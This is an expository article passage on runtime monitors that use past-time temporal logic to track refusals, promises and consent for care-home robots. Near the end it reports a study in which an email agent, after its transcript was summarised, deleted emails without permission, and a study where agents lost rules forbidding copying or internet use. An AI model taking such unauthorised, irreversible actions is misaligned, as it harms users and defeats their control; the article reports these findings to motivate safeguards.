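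Rewriting leaves a formula that shows what the robot still has to do or avoid. It also suits promises without a deadline. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues explain in *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring* that when the trace ends, any remaining "eventually" counts as false and any remaining "always" counts as true. If `F (kept ∨ released)` remains when the robot's day ends, the robot has failed to keep its promise.

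### Monitors on robots

Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, describes a monitoring library that accepts only past operators, so that each verdict depends on events that have already happened. It turns a formula into a network of operators and merges identical parts so that it evaluates them only once. One of its examples is a home robot that warns people when the front door has been open too long, but must not repeat the warning until someone has closed the door. In the notation used here, the second requirement is

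`G (warn → ¬Y (open S warn))`

This has the same form as the norm for draughts, in which the robot may not move again until the person has moved.

Ulus timed Reelay on a desktop-class Xeon processor, checking formulas with time limits against logs of about a million messages each. The fastest version took 75 to 206 nanoseconds per message. A version that reads messages as JSON, a common text format, took 182 to 480 nanoseconds, and the Python version took 2.2 to 3.7 microseconds. Even at its slowest, the Python version could process more than 250,000 messages a second.

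Reelay can also save bandwidth by letting each message contain only the values that have changed. If a message omits a value, Reelay keeps the last one. This works well for facts such as an open door but can go wrong for events. If one message sets `refuse` to true and no later message sets it back to false, the monitor treats the resident as refusing at every step, and she can never reopen the subject.

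Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between a robot's components. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez and colleagues (2022) generate monitors for ROS 2, its second version, from structured requirements. A tool called Ogma translates the requirements for Copilot, which produces monitors in C for systems with strict time limits. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) cites a companion tool to Copilot for verifying the generated code, since a fault in that code could make the monitors' verdicts wrong.

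ROSMonitoring uses one program to intercept messages and another, the oracle, to check them against a formula. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists temporal logic with past operators among the languages an oracle can use.

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends ROSMonitoring to long-running tasks such as driving to a place or moving an arm. In one simulation, a robot receives a request to open its gripper while carrying a box across a room. ROSMonitoring rejects the request, so the robot keeps driving instead of dropping the box, as it does without monitoring. The rule, `G (gripper_open_request → ¬navigation_active)`, refers only to the present. Separate code in the oracle sets `navigation_active` when the robot accepts a destination and clears it when the journey ends. A past-time monitor could derive the same value from `¬finished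 S accepted`.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando also measured the delay, using very short tasks that only calculate a series of numbers. Across 7,600 combinations of settings, monitored runs took a median of 6.52 times as long as unmonitored ones. The median added time per task ranged from about 5 milliseconds for the shortest series to 17 for the longest. The oracle in this test approved everything without evaluating a formula, so the delay came from intercepting, converting and forwarding messages. Ulus's figures come from a different machine and are per message rather than per task, but they are so much smaller that evaluating the logic probably accounts for little of the total added time. A few milliseconds hardly matter for a robot that needs a minute to fetch a glass of water, but they could matter for one that performs many short tasks in a row.

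Messages can also reach a monitor in the wrong order. Suppose the resident waves away the offer of a walk and then says she would like to go after all. If the camera's message arrives after the microphone's, the refusal bit ends up as 1. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues prevent this by holding messages until at least one has arrived on every channel they want to order, and then passing on the one that was published first. A channel used only for refusals would then block all the others until somebody refused. A designer can avoid this by having each channel send a message at every step, even if nothing has happened.

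## Norms about many people, counts and elapsed time

A single refusal bit works for a robot that looks after one resident and makes one kind of request. With several residents, it can forbid acceptable offers and permit unwanted ones. If Anna refuses a walk in the garden and the robot sets the bit, the robot is forbidden to offer Ben a cup of tea. If Ben then asks for tea himself, the robot clears the bit and is allowed to pester Anna about the walk again.

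The designer could give each combination its own name, such as `refuse_anna_walk` or `refuse_ben_tea`, and copy the norm for each one. That works only for residents and requests the designer knows in advance. It doesn't suit promises, because each promise is new.

### Variables for people, requests and promises

In first-order past logic, names can carry variables, so one formula covers every case. Let `refuse(p, r)` mean that person `p` refuses request `r`, and read `∀` as "for every". The refusal norm becomes

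`G ∀p ∀r (ask(p, r) → ¬Y (¬reopen(p, r) S refuse(p, r)))`

A variable keeps its value throughout the formula, so Anna's refusal of a walk ends only when Anna herself brings up walks. With `∃` for "there is", a norm can also depend on a group. This one forbids the robot to take a photograph if anyone present has refused to be in one:

`G (photograph → ¬∃p (present(p) ∧ (¬reopen(p, photo) S refuse(p, photo))))`

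The robot can number each promise as it makes it. The formula `¬(kept(x) ∨ released(x)) S promised(x)` is then true of every number `x` whose promise is open. If the resident's glass of water is promise 1 and her visitor's is promise 2, delivering the first makes `kept(1)` true and leaves promise 2 open. But the robot has to record which promise each delivery keeps.

*First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, uses this logic to check programs. In one example, a program may close a file only if it has opened the file and not closed it since: `∀f (close(f) → Y (¬close(f) S open(f)))`. This formula has the same form as the norm about bus tickets, except for the variable `f`.

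### Tables instead of bits

A monitor for such a formula replaces each stored bit with a table of the values for which the bit would be true. For the refusal norm, each entry in the table pairs a person with a request. The monitor updates the table by the rule for `S`, with sets in place of truth values. The new table contains every pair refused at this step and every pair from the old table whose request the person has not reopened at this step.

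| Step | Event | Standing refusals after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `refuse(anna, walk)` | (anna, walk) |
| 1 | `refuse(ben, tea)` | (anna, walk), (ben, tea) |
| 2 | `reopen(ben, tea)` | (anna, walk) |
| 3 | `ask(ben, tea)` | (anna, walk) |
| 4 | `ask(anna, walk)` | (anna, walk) |

The question at step 3 complies, because the pair is no longer in the table. The question at step 4 is a violation.

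This technique comes from databases. Chomicki (1995), in *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding*, shows how a database can enforce rules about its own past without storing all its earlier states. Alongside the current state, the database keeps auxiliary tables that hold only the historical information the rules need. Chomicki and Toman, in *Implementing temporal integrity constraints using an active DBMS*, describe a compiler that turns rules in past temporal logic into SQL, so that the database enforces them without a separate monitor.

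The auxiliary tables are smaller than the full history because they leave things out. If the care home decides at noon that it wants a report of every refusal that day, Ben's refusal will be missing from the table above, because the robot deleted that row when he asked for tea.

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) extends Chomicki's approach. MonPoly evaluates a formula from its smallest parts upwards and keeps the intermediate tables for the next step. It searches for values that violate the norm, so its report would include both Anna and the walk.

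No finite table can list every pair for which `¬reopen(p, r)` is true, because these include all pairs that nobody is reopening now, even those with people the robot has never met. MonPoly accepts a negation only where another part of the formula keeps the result finite. The refusal condition meets this requirement because every pair in its table must come from an actual refusal.

Havelund and colleagues' tool, DejaVu, allows negation anywhere. It numbers values in order of first appearance and describes a set by a condition on the binary digits of those numbers. If Anna, Ben and Carla have the codes 000, 001 and 010, the set of Anna and Carla is "first digit 0 and last digit 0". DejaVu stores the condition as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts appear only once. To negate a set, it swaps the two outcomes at the ends of the graph. This also works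 for people who have not appeared yet, because the diagram already covers their codes.

Both the number of events and the number of different values affect how well these monitors scale. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked logs of over 26 billion events, which spanned two years and took up 0.4 terabytes. They split the logs into slices and ran many copies of MonPoly on them after the events had been recorded, so the result doesn't show how well one copy would perform on live events. Still, a robot that recorded an event every five seconds for ten hours a day would take almost 10,000 years to record that many.

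*Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* explains that a first-order monitor may need more and more memory as new values appear. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) prove in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* that, under certain restrictions, memory use is at most polynomial in the number of data values that have appeared. A fixed list of residents and requests therefore keeps memory use bounded, however long the robot runs.

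Promise numbers keep growing. A kept promise leaves the table of open promises, but in the design that Havelund and colleagues describe, its number stays on the list of known values. This hardly matters in practice, because 20-digit binary codes would last 57 years at 50 promises a day.

### Querying a store of events

A robot can also store every event and work out the state of its norms only when it needs it. *Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) presents a language for this. It distinguishes a norm schema, such as "the robot brings water within ten minutes of promising it", from its instances, such as the promise to Anna at two o'clock. Each kind of event has its own database table, in which every row has a key and a time. For each schema, Custard generates one SQL query per stage of a norm's life, and each query returns every instance that has reached that stage.

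With minutes as the unit of time, the schema for water could be

```
commitment WaterPromise robot to resident
create Promised
detach Promised except Released [0, Promised + 10]
discharge Delivered [0, Promised + 10]
```

Suppose the tables contain three promises, matched across tables by their numbers:

| Promise | To | Promised | Delivered | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Anna | 14:00 | 14:06 | |
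| 18 | Ben | 14:02 | | |
| 19 | Anna | 14:05 | | 14:08 |

At 14:20 the five queries return:

| Stage | Meaning for this schema | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| created | the robot made the promise | 17, 18, 19 |
| detached | nobody released the robot in time | 17, 18 |
| discharged | the robot delivered in time | 17 |
| expired | the resident released the robot in time | 19 |
| violated | the time ran out without a delivery or a release | 18 |

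At 14:05 the robot hadn't delivered the water, but the query for violations would not yet return promise 18, because Custard treats an event as absent only after the period for it has ended. Chopra and Singh prove that, as a result, later events never remove a violation Custard has reported.

This guarantee requires every exception to have a time limit. If the resident could release the robot at any time, Custard could never rule out a release and would never report a violation. Chopra and Singh's first example has this problem. A company that stores health records promises to authorise a third party if the patient allows it, "except" if the patient revokes the permission. The exception has no time limit, so under their definitions the company could never violate that commitment.

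The generated SQL is dozens of nested lines long even for a simple norm, so writing it by hand would be error-prone. Storing all the events also takes more space than a monitor's tables, but it lets the care home apply a new norm to events from before it introduced the norm.

### The storage these norms need

A care home with 200 residents and 50 types of request has 10,000 pairs of a person and a request. One refusal flag for each pair takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. Storing the time of the latest refusal for each pair, at 8 bytes per time, takes 80,000 bytes, which is less than an ordinary photograph. A table that lists only the standing refusals is usually smaller. Each entry needs one byte for the person, one for the request and 8 for the time, so 300 refusals would take 3,000 bytes.

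Finding the right row is harder than storing it. The robot has to recognise that the woman in the corridor is Anna, and that "a turn round the garden" is the walk she refused. If it records Anna's refusal under Ben's name, it will ask her again and stop asking him. The logic does not help with either kind of recognition, because these monitors test only whether two values are equal. In Ulus's monitoring library Reelay, for instance, variables stand for strings of text, and `walk` and `stroll` are different strings.

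### Elapsed time

`Y`, `O`, `H` and `S` depend on the order of steps, not how long they take, so they can't express "don't ask again within 24 hours". Metric past operators add a time interval. With hours as the unit, `O[0,24] refuse` is true if someone refused at most 24 hours ago, and `¬reopen S[0,24] refuse` also requires that nobody has reopened the subject since then.

How much the robot must remember depends on the interval. For `O[0,24] refuse`, it needs only the time of the latest refusal, because if that one is more than 24 hours old, so are all the others. For `O[24,∞) refuse`, which means a refusal at least 24 hours ago, it needs only the time of the earliest.

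To check an interval with a limit at each end, a robot needs to store more than the time of the latest event. Suppose the robot should offer a refused tablet again when `O[23,24] refuse` is true, meaning that the resident refused it between 23 and 24 hours ago. The resident refuses at 9:00 on Monday and again at 9:30. At 8:15 on Tuesday, the first refusal is 23 hours 15 minutes old, so the condition is true. A robot that had stored only the latest refusal would calculate an age of 22 hours 45 minutes and not offer the tablet.

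The robot can save space by storing the periods when the condition will be true, instead of the time of every refusal in the last 24 hours. The 9:00 refusal makes the condition true from 8:00 to 9:00 the next day, and the 9:30 refusal makes it true from 8:30 to 9:30. These periods overlap, so the robot merges them into one from 8:00 to 9:30. Every merged period lasts at least an hour, so the robot never has to store more than 24 at once. Reelay also uses sets of intervals for its timed operators.

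| Condition | Stored for each person and request | For 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| `O refuse` | one bit | 1,250 bytes |
| `O[0,24] refuse` | the latest time | 80,000 bytes |
| `O[24,∞) refuse` | the earliest time | 80,000 bytes |
| `O[23,24] refuse` | up to 24 periods, or 48 times | 3,840,000 bytes |

Two-sided intervals also make it harder to verify a design before the robot runs. *MightyPPL* (Ho, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that translates metric formulas, including past ones, into timed automata, which are automata with clocks. A designer can use these to check whether a model of the robot could break a norm. For a two-sided interval, the automaton may have to track many overlapping periods. In an earlier tool, MightyL, this made the number of states grow exponentially. MightyPPL merges the periods so that they no longer overlap, and was more than a hundred times faster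 in some tests.

Time limits also change what past operators add to future ones. Ho and colleagues point out that past operators let metric interval temporal logic, the logic behind their tool, express conditions that it cannot express with future operators alone.

#### Long gaps between steps

Many robots record a step only when something happens, which can make metric formulas give wrong results. One example is the norm `G (ask → ¬Y (¬reopen S[0,24] refuse))`. The resident refuses at 9:00 on Monday, the last event of the day is at 20:00, and the robot is about to ask again at 10:00 on Tuesday. `Y` moves the evaluation back to 20:00 on Monday, when the refusal was 11 hours old, so the norm forbids the question even though 25 hours have passed since the refusal.

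The operators in MightyPPL avoid this error. Their "since" operator ignores events at the present step, as `Y` does here, but measures the time up to the present, so the designer can leave out the `Y`.

Gaps between steps can also hide a violation. With minutes as the unit, a promise `x` is overdue if `¬(kept(x) ∨ released(x)) S[10,∞) promised(x)` is true, so the designer no longer needs a separate event for the deadline. Suppose the robot promises water at 14:00 and brings it at 14:15, with no events in between. The formula is false at 14:00 because the promise is new, and false at 14:15 because the promise has been kept. A monitor that evaluates the formula only at these two steps misses the violation, although the water was five minutes late. Ulus raises this objection to MonPoly. Reelay can also evaluate formulas over the time between messages. For other monitors, the robot can add an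 empty step every few seconds, which also makes the error in the previous example negligible.

### Counting

Suppose the robot should give up on an invitation after making it three times. Nested operators can express "asked at least three times":

`O (ask ∧ Y O (ask ∧ Y O ask))`

Each `Y` moves to an earlier step, so the formula can't count the same question twice. A monitor stores three bits for the formula, recording whether there have been at least one, two and three questions. A counter that stops at three has four possible values, so it needs only two bits. For a hundred questions, the formula has a hundred nested parts and needs a hundred bits, while a counter needs seven. For small numbers, the formula has the advantage that a designer can easily specify when the count restarts. If each event has its own step, replacing every `O` with `¬reopen S` counts only the questions since the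 resident last raised the subject.

"Three times in the last 24 hours" is harder to express. Putting `[0,24]` on each `O` doesn't work, because each interval after the first is measured back from the question matched by the previous `O`, so the three questions could be spread over almost three days. Shorter intervals would miss some cases, such as two questions 20 hours apart if each interval were 8 hours. Ho and colleagues note that metric interval temporal logic can't express even "at least twice within the next 10 time units". MightyPPL therefore includes Pnueli modalities, which require several events to occur in a given order within one interval. The past version can express the limit on invitations by listing `ask` three times. A robot needs only the times of the last three questions to check it, because the limit is reached exactly when the oldest of the three is at most 24 hours old.

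MonPoly handles counts with SQL-like operators for totals, which Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*. An example in the MonPoly paper forbids bank customers to withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her total of $12,000. The formula has to include the step of each withdrawal, because otherwise both would produce the same row, "Alice, 6,000", and a table lists a row only once. A robot that counted its invitations without recording their steps would likewise never count more than one.

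Custard can also count events. In one example, the company that stores health records must declare a third party "out of compliance" if it has forwarded a patient's data more than twice in a year. Custard dates every total to the end of its period, because a sum could still fall if some amounts were negative. It treats counts the same way, even though they can't fall. The company's duty would therefore begin only at the end of the year, even if the third violation came in January. A simple counter would reach three as soon as that violation occurred.

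### Even and odd numbers

Suppose the resident has a button that switches "do not disturb" on and off. The trace contains only the event `press`, and the robot must stay out of the room after an odd number of presses. No pure-past formula can express this condition, although the robot can track it with a flag that it reverses at every press.

To see why, consider a trace in which the resident presses the button at every step. The correct answer then alternates forever. The value of a pure-past formula, however, always stops changing at some point on this trace:

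1. Each name has the same value at every step.
2. If `p` and `q` have stopped changing, then `¬p` and `p ∧ q` have too, and `Y p` stops one step later.
3. From then on, `p S q` is always true if `q` is true, and always false if both are false. If only `p` is true, it keeps the value it already had.
4. `O` and `H` can be defined with `S`, so every larger formula also stops changing.

According to De Giacomo and colleagues, pure-past formulas express exactly the same conditions as star-free regular expressions, patterns that can use sequence, choice and negation but not "repeat this any number of times". Some flags therefore have no equivalent pure-past formula.

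Pure-past dynamic logic, which De Giacomo and colleagues also define, removes this limit by adding repetition. `⟪ρ⟫ start` means that the robot can read its trace backwards from now to the first step along the pattern `ρ`. In the pattern, `;` means "and before that", and `*` means "any number of times". An even number of presses is

`⟪(¬press)*; (press; (¬press)*; press; (¬press)*)*⟫ start`

The outer repetition matches the presses in pairs and allows any number of other steps between presses. The backward reading ends at the first step without checking that step's events, so the trace should begin with a step at which nobody presses the button. This logic can express every condition that a finite automaton can recognise, and the size of the automaton for a formula is still at most exponential in the formula's length.

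Havelund and Peled, in *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification*, trace the discovery of such limits in temporal logic to Wolper in 1983. They extend the logic with rules that can define a new name from its own previous value, as in `quiet ↔ (press ↔ ¬Y quiet)`, which reverses `quiet` at each press. This is easier to read than the repeated pattern, although it amounts to a flag. If the button has a light that shows whether "do not disturb" is on, the robot can record the light as a fact, so the designer doesn't need to count presses.

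### Memory for equal treatment

A small change in the wording of a norm can greatly change how much a robot must remember. The robot at the door, for example, either admits visitors or sends them to the front desk. If it must treat anyone who matches the first visitor on *n* features as it treated her, it stores her *n* features and whether it admitted her, which takes *n* + 1 bits. If it must be consistent with every earlier visitor, it has to remember, for each of the 2ⁿ kinds of visitor, whether it has admitted that kind, sent it to the desk or not met it yet. Two bits per kind are enough.

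| Features | Consistent with the first visitor | Consistent with every earlier visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 bits | 1 byte |
| 10 | 11 bits | 256 bytes |
| 20 | 21 bits | 262,144 bytes |
| 30 | 31 bits | about 268 million bytes |

No method can avoid this growth in the worst case, because telling apart the states of the automaton in the proof by Laroussinie and colleagues takes on the order of 2ⁿ bits.

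Variables shorten the formula but not the memory. If `k` stands for a kind of visitor, meaning a full combination of features, the norm is

`G ∀k ((admit(k) → ¬Y O redirect(k)) ∧ (redirect(k) → ¬Y O admit(k)))`

This stays the same length however many features there are. The monitor's tables, though, contain only the kinds of visitor that have come to the door, usually far fewer than 2ⁿ. With 50 visitors a day, the robot meets at most 18,250 kinds in a year. At 30 features, each kind takes 4 bytes, including the answer, so the tables need at most 73,000 bytes instead of 268 million. If the manager wants consistency only within a day, the robot can empty the tables every night and will never need more than 200 bytes.

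## Missed events, false records and forgetting

A robot can only store what it has recognised. If the resident says no to a walk and the robot takes it for a cough, `refuse` is false in that row of the trace, and the update rules carry the mistake forward just as they would carry a correct value. How long the mistake does harm depends on the operator:

| Error | Strict norm, `Y O refuse` | Temporary norm, `Y (¬reopen S refuse)` |
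|---|---|---|
| Missed refusal | free to ask until the robot recognises another refusal | free to ask until the robot recognises another refusal |
| False refusal | blocked for the rest of the trace | blocked until the robot recognises a reopening |
| Missed reopening | no effect | blocked until the robot recognises another reopening |
| False reopening | no effect | free to ask until the robot recognises another refusal |

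The strict norm ignores reopenings, so mistakes about them have no effect, but a single falsely recorded refusal permanently silences the robot. With other operators, an error in `Y refuse` lasts only one step, but if the robot fails to recognise the resident's room at even one step, `H in_room` is false for the rest of the trace.

Even a robot that recognises refusals well will often miss at least one. If it recognises each refusal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of catching all of 20 refusals and a 64% chance of missing at least one. At 0.99 the chance of missing one is still 18%, and to bring it below 5% the robot would have to recognise about 99.75% of refusals. In practice the errors probably cluster. For example, a robot that has trouble hearing one soft-spoken resident will miss most of her refusals but few of her neighbour's.

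False refusals can be frequent even if the error rate is low, because the robot listens at every step. With 7,200 steps in a day and one false refusal per 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one in a day is 51%. A designer can reduce this chance by counting a "no" as a refusal only if the robot asked at the same step or the one before, written `no ∧ (ask ∨ Y ask)`. If the robot asks 20 questions a day, a false refusal can occur at no more than 40 steps, and the chance drops to 0.4%. However, the robot will then ignore a resident who says, unprompted, that she never wants to hear about the garden again.

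### A third value

So far, every name has been true or false. A robot that couldn't make out the answer over the television has to enter one or the other, and either may be wrong. It can instead enter "unknown" and carry that value through the update rules. The usual way to calculate with it comes from the logician Stephen Kleene:

- "Not unknown" is unknown.
- "True or unknown" is true, and "false or unknown" is unknown.
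- "False and unknown" is false, and "true and unknown" is unknown.

The rule for "since" stays the same: `refuse` is true now, or `reopen` is false now and the previous value was true. In the next trace, the robot can't make out the answer at step 1.

| Step | What the robot detects | `refuse` | `reopen` | `O refuse` | `¬reopen S refuse` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | its own question | false | false | false | false |
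| 1 | an unclear answer | unknown | false | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | nothing | false | false | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | a reopening | false | true | unknown | false |
| 4 | a refusal | true | false | true | true |

The since formula becomes false at step 3 whatever the answer at step 1 was, because "false and unknown" is false. `O refuse` stays unknown until a clear refusal makes it true. The monitor needs two bits per stored value instead of one.

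*Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, by Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, develops this kind of monitor for past formulas. It was designed for a proposed medical device data recorder that saves a snapshot at regular intervals and loses the exact order of events within each interval. The monitor reports "true" or "false" only if the formula has that value for every order that fits the recording. In tests of 625 random formulas on 40 random traces, the final verdict was unknown in 15.6% of the 25,000 combinations. But once an unknown value had appeared, it lasted to the end of the trace in 51% of cases. Formulas with *since* as their main operator tended to return to a definite value, because the latest events were often enough to determine it.

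Kleene's tables sometimes give "unknown" when the answer is certain. If the resident clearly said either yes or no but the robot can't tell which, `consent` and `refuse` are both unknown, and so is `consent ∨ refuse`, although one of the two must be true. Wang, Ayoub and their co-authors acknowledge this flaw, which leaves some verdicts unknown when they could be settled but never makes a verdict wrong.

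### Traces with gaps

"Unknown" helps only if the robot knows that it has missed something. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, distinguish four errors in a trace: a step disappears, a step changes into another, a step appears twice, or two neighbouring steps swap places. Missing a refusal in an otherwise correct step counts as a change, as does recording a refusal that never happened. Repeating a step can also create a false violation. If the robot asks and the resident refuses within one step, the refusal norm is satisfied, but if that step appears twice, the robot seems to ask again straight after a refusal.

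In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister call a property immune to an error if the error can't change whether the property holds. They prove that a property immune to one occurrence of such an error is immune to any number of occurrences, so a designer has to consider only a single repetition or a single swap.

Missing messages are harder to deal with. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that a monitor can't always give a correct answer, by a deadline, without ever answering "unknown". Their theorem covers violations whose evidence comes from at least two devices, when an adversary can block messages. The idea carries over to a robot that relies on a bedside microphone:

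1. On one afternoon, the resident refuses, but the microphone's message never reaches the robot. The robot then asks again.
2. On another afternoon, she doesn't refuse, the microphone sends nothing, and the robot asks again.
3. The monitor has received exactly the same messages on both afternoons, so it must give the same verdict.
4. "Violation" is wrong on the second afternoon and "no violation" is wrong on the first.

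If devices never invent events, receiving a message proves that the event happened, but not receiving one doesn't prove that it didn't. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026) applies this to formulas with "once". If `O refuse` is true on the messages received, it is true in fact, but if it is false on those messages, the monitor needs evidence that none are missing before concluding that it is false in fact. A formula with "since" can be wrong in either direction, because a lost `reopen` can make it wrongly true and a lost `refuse` can make it wrongly false.

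Kekatos and colleagues have each device number its messages so that a monitor can detect missing ones. If numbers 7 and 9 arrive without 8, the monitor detects that 8 is missing or late. Losing the last message leaves no gap in the numbers, so each device also regularly reports the highest number it has sent. If that report doesn't arrive in time, the monitor treats the device as unavailable. In experiments with a swarm of surveillance robots planned by a language model, this method never reported that there was no violation when one had occurred, while a simpler coordinator without these safeguards did so three times. But numbering reveals only lost messages, not wrong ones. If a device with a microphone records "no" as "now", its messages can still be complete and correctly numbered.

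After a gap, the monitor has to find its way back to a definite value. Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister (2017), in *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, give an algorithm that identifies which formulas allow this and builds a monitor for them. They start from formulas of the standard future-time logic, but the method works on the resulting automaton. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, describe how it works:

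1. A special symbol takes the place of each lost event, and the monitor moves to an extra state whose output is "?".
2. The algorithm looks in advance for events that lead to the same next state from every state the monitor might have been in.
3. When such an event arrives after the gap, the monitor leaves the extra state and continues normally.

Some events determine a formula's current value regardless of what happened earlier. Both `refuse` and `reopen` do this for `¬reopen S refuse`, but only `refuse` does for `O refuse`. Pressing the "do not disturb" button doesn't, because each press switches it between on and off. If the robot misses one press, it can't tell from later presses whether the resident wants to be left alone.

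A gap in the log doesn't always prevent a verdict. Taleb and colleagues discuss a policy similar to the refusal norm, under which a server may process a request only if a firewall has not already denied it. If the log fails when the server may have processed the request, but contains no earlier denial, the policy holds whether or not the server processed it. Similarly, if no refusal was in force, a robot complied with the norm even if it has lost the record of whether it asked about a walk.

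Late messages can also settle an unknown value. The monitor in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) starts with a single gap covering all of time. Each message splits a gap at the time of the event it reports, and verdicts become definite as the remaining gaps fill up or turn out to be empty. The prototype processes hundreds of events per second when messages arrive out of order, which is more than enough for a care home.

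Taleb and colleagues also describe monitors that estimate probabilities. A simple version suits the robot that recognizes 95% of refusals. Suppose the resident refuses half of all proposed walks, and the robot never mistakes an acceptance for a refusal. When it detects no refusal, the chance that she refused is 0.025 / 0.525, or about 4.8%. A designer can then decide how much risk is acceptable for a walk and for a photograph.

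### Asking the person

The simplest way for the robot to find out whether the resident refused is to ask her, but "Would you like to go for a walk or not?" is another proposal. If she did refuse, asking this breaks the refusal norm.

A designer can give the clarifying question its own name, `check`, so that it doesn't count as `ask`. The robot could then pester her with checks instead, so they need a limit too. With `unclear` for an answer that the robot couldn't make out, the norm

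`G (check → Y (¬check S unclear))`

allows one check per unclear answer, just as each bus ticket allows one ride. The wording and timing matter as well. "Sorry, was that a no?" is ordinary politeness a second after the answer and tiresome an hour later. The robot can also avoid a question altogether by saying "I'll leave the walk for today, then", which gives her a chance to correct it.

Her reply has to change the stored value. If she says "yes, that was a no", the robot records `refuse`. If she says she would love to go, it records `reopen`. But if she says she never answered, neither event fits, and the value would stay unknown. The designer needs a further event, such as `no_refusal`, and the formula could then be `¬(reopen ∨ no_refusal) S refuse`.

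The robot checks only if it notices that the answer was unclear. When it confidently hears the wrong word, the first sign of the error may be the resident's complaint that she has already said no. A robot that keeps only the current bits can correct the refusal bit from then on. If it also keeps its log, it can insert the refusal at the right step, rerun the monitor, and find that its second question was a violation.

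### The memory of a language model

A robot driven by a language model may use a transcript of past events instead of a refusal bit. The model rereads the transcript whenever it chooses what to say or do. It can recognise that "a turn round the garden" is the walk the resident refused, and it can answer questions about the past that no designer foresaw. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When the transcript approaches that limit, many programs have a model write a summary and discard the rest, so the refusal is lost unless the summary mentions it.

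*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before the program summarised the transcript. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the condition. Repeating the condition after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13. Written with past operators, the user's condition is `G (delete → Y O go_ahead)`, and a monitor would need one bit of memory to check it, however long the session lasted.

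Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such conditions on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of transcript. The best remedy was to extract the conditions and store them separately from the summary, which preserved over 90%. The stored conditions are similar to a list of flags, except that each entry is a sentence instead of a bit.

Larger models also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents based on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. One task, rebuilding a program, had three rules: the agent could not copy the program, use the internet or derive the new version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real sessions with users, summaries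 dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can often recover its progress from its files, while a rule may exist only in the conversation. A resident's refusal is also an instruction that may exist only in the conversation.

The evidence is mixed for models working without summaries. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), models followed a rule in about 91% of cases at turn 3 of a dialogue and 90% at turn 12, and the failures came mostly from one unstable model. Some models could repeat the rule when asked and still break it one turn later, so a robot that can recite a resident's refusal may not respect it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer decline in long conversations. Accuracy fell by over 40% when models had to follow several constraints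 at once, and by more than 9% when users added or replaced constraints during the conversation. The second result is relevant to refusals that a resident later withdraws.

The steepest decline comes from interactive stories, where a model must stay consistent with what it has already established. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.2, had a survival rate of 42% after 20 turns, and only 3.5% of all runs reached turn 100 without an explicit conflict. None of these studies used robots, and the story figures probably exaggerate the problem for a robot with two or three open promises, because a story contains far more commitments than an afternoon in a care home.

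A designer can combine the two kinds of memory by having the language model decide whether the resident's words count as `refuse` and a monitor store the result. The model can still misclassify her words, but a refusal stored by the monitor can no longer be lost when the model summarises the conversation.

### Release, expiry and deletion

Some forgetting is desirable, and the formulas for promises and refusals already provide for it with events such as `released` and `new_day`. Expiry also limits the damage from recognition errors. If refusals lapse every morning, a falsely recorded refusal blocks the robot for at most a day, even if the resident never mentions walks again.

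Once the resident has forgiven the robot for breaking a promise, `¬forgive S breach` is false, so the robot need not keep apologising. `O breach` is still true because forgiveness doesn't erase the event, and the care home may want to know about the breach when it decides whether the robot needs repair.

Deleting data is different. Suppose a resident asks the care home to delete everything the robot has stored about her. If the robot deletes only its log, the bits remain, and they are information about her too. If it also resets the bits to their starting values, it changes which norms apply:

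| Stored condition | Value after the reset | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal stands | false | the robot may ask again |
| Consent to touch stands | false | the robot must ask for consent again |
| A promise is open | false | the robot no longer owes anything |
| The robot has never broken a promise (`H ¬breach`) | true | earlier breaches disappear |

When a resident asks for more privacy, resetting her consent to false is the safer choice, but resetting her refusal to false may lead the robot to suggest walks again. The designer could set the refusal to "unknown" instead, or ask her whether the robot may keep that one bit. Language models make this harder because the refusal may appear in several summaries in different words. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for when language models should forget long-term memories, also checks that they still use a memory when it is helpful.

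### A fresh start

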